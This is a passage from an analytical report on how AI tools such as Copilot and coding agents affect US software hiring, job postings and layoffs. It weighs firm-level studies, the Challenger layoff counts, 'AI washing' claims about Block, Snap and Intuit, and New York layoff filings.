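The first two rows probably understate the total, since they leave out most or all of the effect on firms that would have bought Copilot anyway. The third row assumes that these firms reacted in the same way as the others. They may have cut hiring less, either because they started with an earlier version or because they used the tool to take on more projects. But they may also have cut it more, so the 51% is not a strict upper limit.

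Hiring also fell at firms that never bought Copilot during the study, where the monthly technical hiring rate dropped from 2.7% in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Some of their staff may have used other AI tools, but Copilot had little competition among large companies at the time. Interest rates, the correction after the pandemic, and a change in how the US taxes software research plausibly explain much of the decline that AI doesn't.

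### Job postings at companies exposed to agents

Few companies publish how much they use AI agents. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, inferred it from share prices. They took weekly data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of AI models, and counted the tokens in responses that ended with the model calling a tool, for example to run code. For each listed company they then estimated

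*r* = *a* + *βg* + *cm*,

where *r* is the weekly return on the company's shares, *g* is the growth in agent tokens that week and *m* is the return on the whole market. A company with a high *β* is one whose shares tended to do better when the use of agents grew quickly.

Companies with higher exposure later had lower growth in job postings. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure, roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth, predicted 2.11% lower growth over the next six months. In the six months after the release of Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025, the same difference in exposure, measured just before the release, went with 4.73% lower growth (interval about 1.6% to 7.8%). The relationship was not significant in the months before the release. The lower growth was in junior and mid-level postings, with no significant change in senior ones.

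The weak point is the measure of exposure, *β*. Each estimate uses only 26 weeks of share prices, which move for many reasons. If investors were worried about tariffs in the weeks when agent use jumped, *β* would partly measure exposure to tariffs. As a check, Borri and colleagues examined company filings and found that one standard deviation more exposure raised the chance of a later mention of AI agents by 1.39 percentage points, from an average of 5.5%. So *β* seems to capture something about agents, but a company can mention agents without using them.

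The study also provides little evidence about software jobs. The estimate for high-technology and telecommunications companies was small and not significant, although one would expect the clearest effect there if agents were mainly replacing programmers. The largest estimate, 6.71%, was for health companies. Retailers and makers of consumer goods placed about 41% of the postings. All these companies employ some developers, but the broad occupational group that includes developers also includes managers and nurses.

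### Why vacancies can recover anyway

Both results are consistent with the rise of almost 15% in US software postings that Indeed Hiring Lab reports. The studies measure differences between firms, and postings can rise at all firms while rising more slowly at some. Suppose two groups of firms each advertise 100 software jobs, and demand then rises by 20%. The first group now advertises 120 jobs. AI reduces the second group's postings to 7.6% below that, or 111. Total postings still rise by about 15%.

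Something similar happened in the agent study. Nine months after the release of Claude Code 2.0, postings had grown by about 7% at the least exposed quarter of companies and fallen by about 1% at the most exposed quarter.

The studies and the vacancy data also cover different jobs, periods and employers. Most of the recent increase in software postings was for senior roles, whereas both studies found declines in less senior roles. The Copilot data end in June 2025, only four months after the start of Indeed's comparison. Like the payroll data, both studies leave out new companies.

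For the same reason, neither study can show whether AI has raised or lowered the total number of engineering jobs. Comparing firms cancels out anything that affects them all equally. If cheaper software led thousands of small companies to hire their first developer, neither study would count those jobs. If firms with AI took customers from rivals, which then hired fewer people, the comparison would miss part of the loss.

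Job postings recovered while agents spread, which is evidence against the stronger claim that agents are steadily shrinking software hiring as a whole. It doesn't prove that agents caused the recovery. SIEPR mentions a study in which employment grew by 10% in the two years after companies adopted AI, but if those companies resembled Copilot's buyers, many were already growing faster than other companies before they adopted it.

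### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The share was 28% in November. A Challenger executive quoted in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) said that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI too.

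The *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts technology companies' announced job cuts at 178,450, up 16% on the same period of 2025, while cuts across all industries fell by 41%. Technology is doing worse than the rest of the economy by this measure, but the count relies on employers' own explanations. It also covers announced plans for all kinds of jobs, so it doesn't show how many engineers lost work.

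Narayanan and Kapoor think most of those explanations are "AI washing", meaning companies blame AI for cuts they make for other reasons. They examine three well-known cases from 2026.

Block, which makes the payment service Cash App, announced 4,000 layoffs in February. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI let the company work in smaller, flatter teams, and pointed to improvements in models in late 2025. Critics note that Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist at Block who turned down a 75% raise and quit wrote that she had seen very limited productivity gains.

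Snap laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason and said AI generated 65% of the company's new code. But an activist investor had been demanding cost cuts, and Snap had lost money in every full year since going public in 2017. About 150 of the jobs were in various roles in its augmented reality division, and those cuts look more like shrinking one product than replacing programmers across the company.

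Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, announced about 3,000 job cuts in May, at the same time as deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. Reporters connected the two, but Intuit's chief executive said "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company was removing layers of management and jobs that mostly involved coordination.

The critics make a good case that AI was not the only cause of the layoffs at Block or Snap, but they don't show that it played no part. When a company needs to save money, managers who believe that agents can write most of the code may choose to keep fewer engineers. AI can also lead to layoffs without doing anyone's work, because some companies cut staff to free up cash for AI investment, as SIEPR points out.

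Employers have reason to exaggerate AI's role. In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of US hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because that explanation is received better than financial trouble. A Forrester analyst says he asks companies planning AI layoffs whether they have a tested AI system ready to do the work, and nine out of ten do not.

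AI is cited for a much smaller share of layoffs in New York's official records than in the announcements. Employers there must notify the state of mass layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has included a box to tick if AI was involved. None of the more than 160 companies that filed notices in the first full year ticked it. By late May 2026, one company had: the coffee maker Nespresso, whose layoffs covered 46 of about 25,000 affected workers, or 0.2%.

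That share is about a hundredth of the 21% in Challenger's count, though the two figures cover different places and periods. Employers may talk up AI in public to impress investors but avoid mentioning it on a government form so as not to invite questions. The filings are decent evidence that few employers will formally say AI replaced their staff, but they would miss any company that only stopped hiring juniors.

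*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report which estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would have predicted, mainly because employers hired fewer people. The estimate assumes that the trend from 2005 to 2019 would have continued, and the researchers accept that interest rates and earlier over-hiring may explain some of the gap.

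### Cuts made in anticipation of AI

Companies can also cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. In a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% said they had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39% said they had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% said they had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use.

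Narayanan and Kapoor take the tenfold gap between the large reductions as a sign that executives are falling for misleading stories about AI. That may be true of many executives, but a cut made in advance isn't necessarily a mistake, since models have improved quickly. If agents take over the work, the jobs probably won't come back. Otherwise, companies will have to hire again, and the cuts they made because of AI will have been temporary.

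The survey may also overstate how strongly expectations drive hiring, because executives have the same reasons to cite AI in a survey as in public. Frank and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers showed randomly chosen employers evidence of what AI can do. The employers raised their estimates of how much white-collar work AI could automate but did not change their hiring plans to match.
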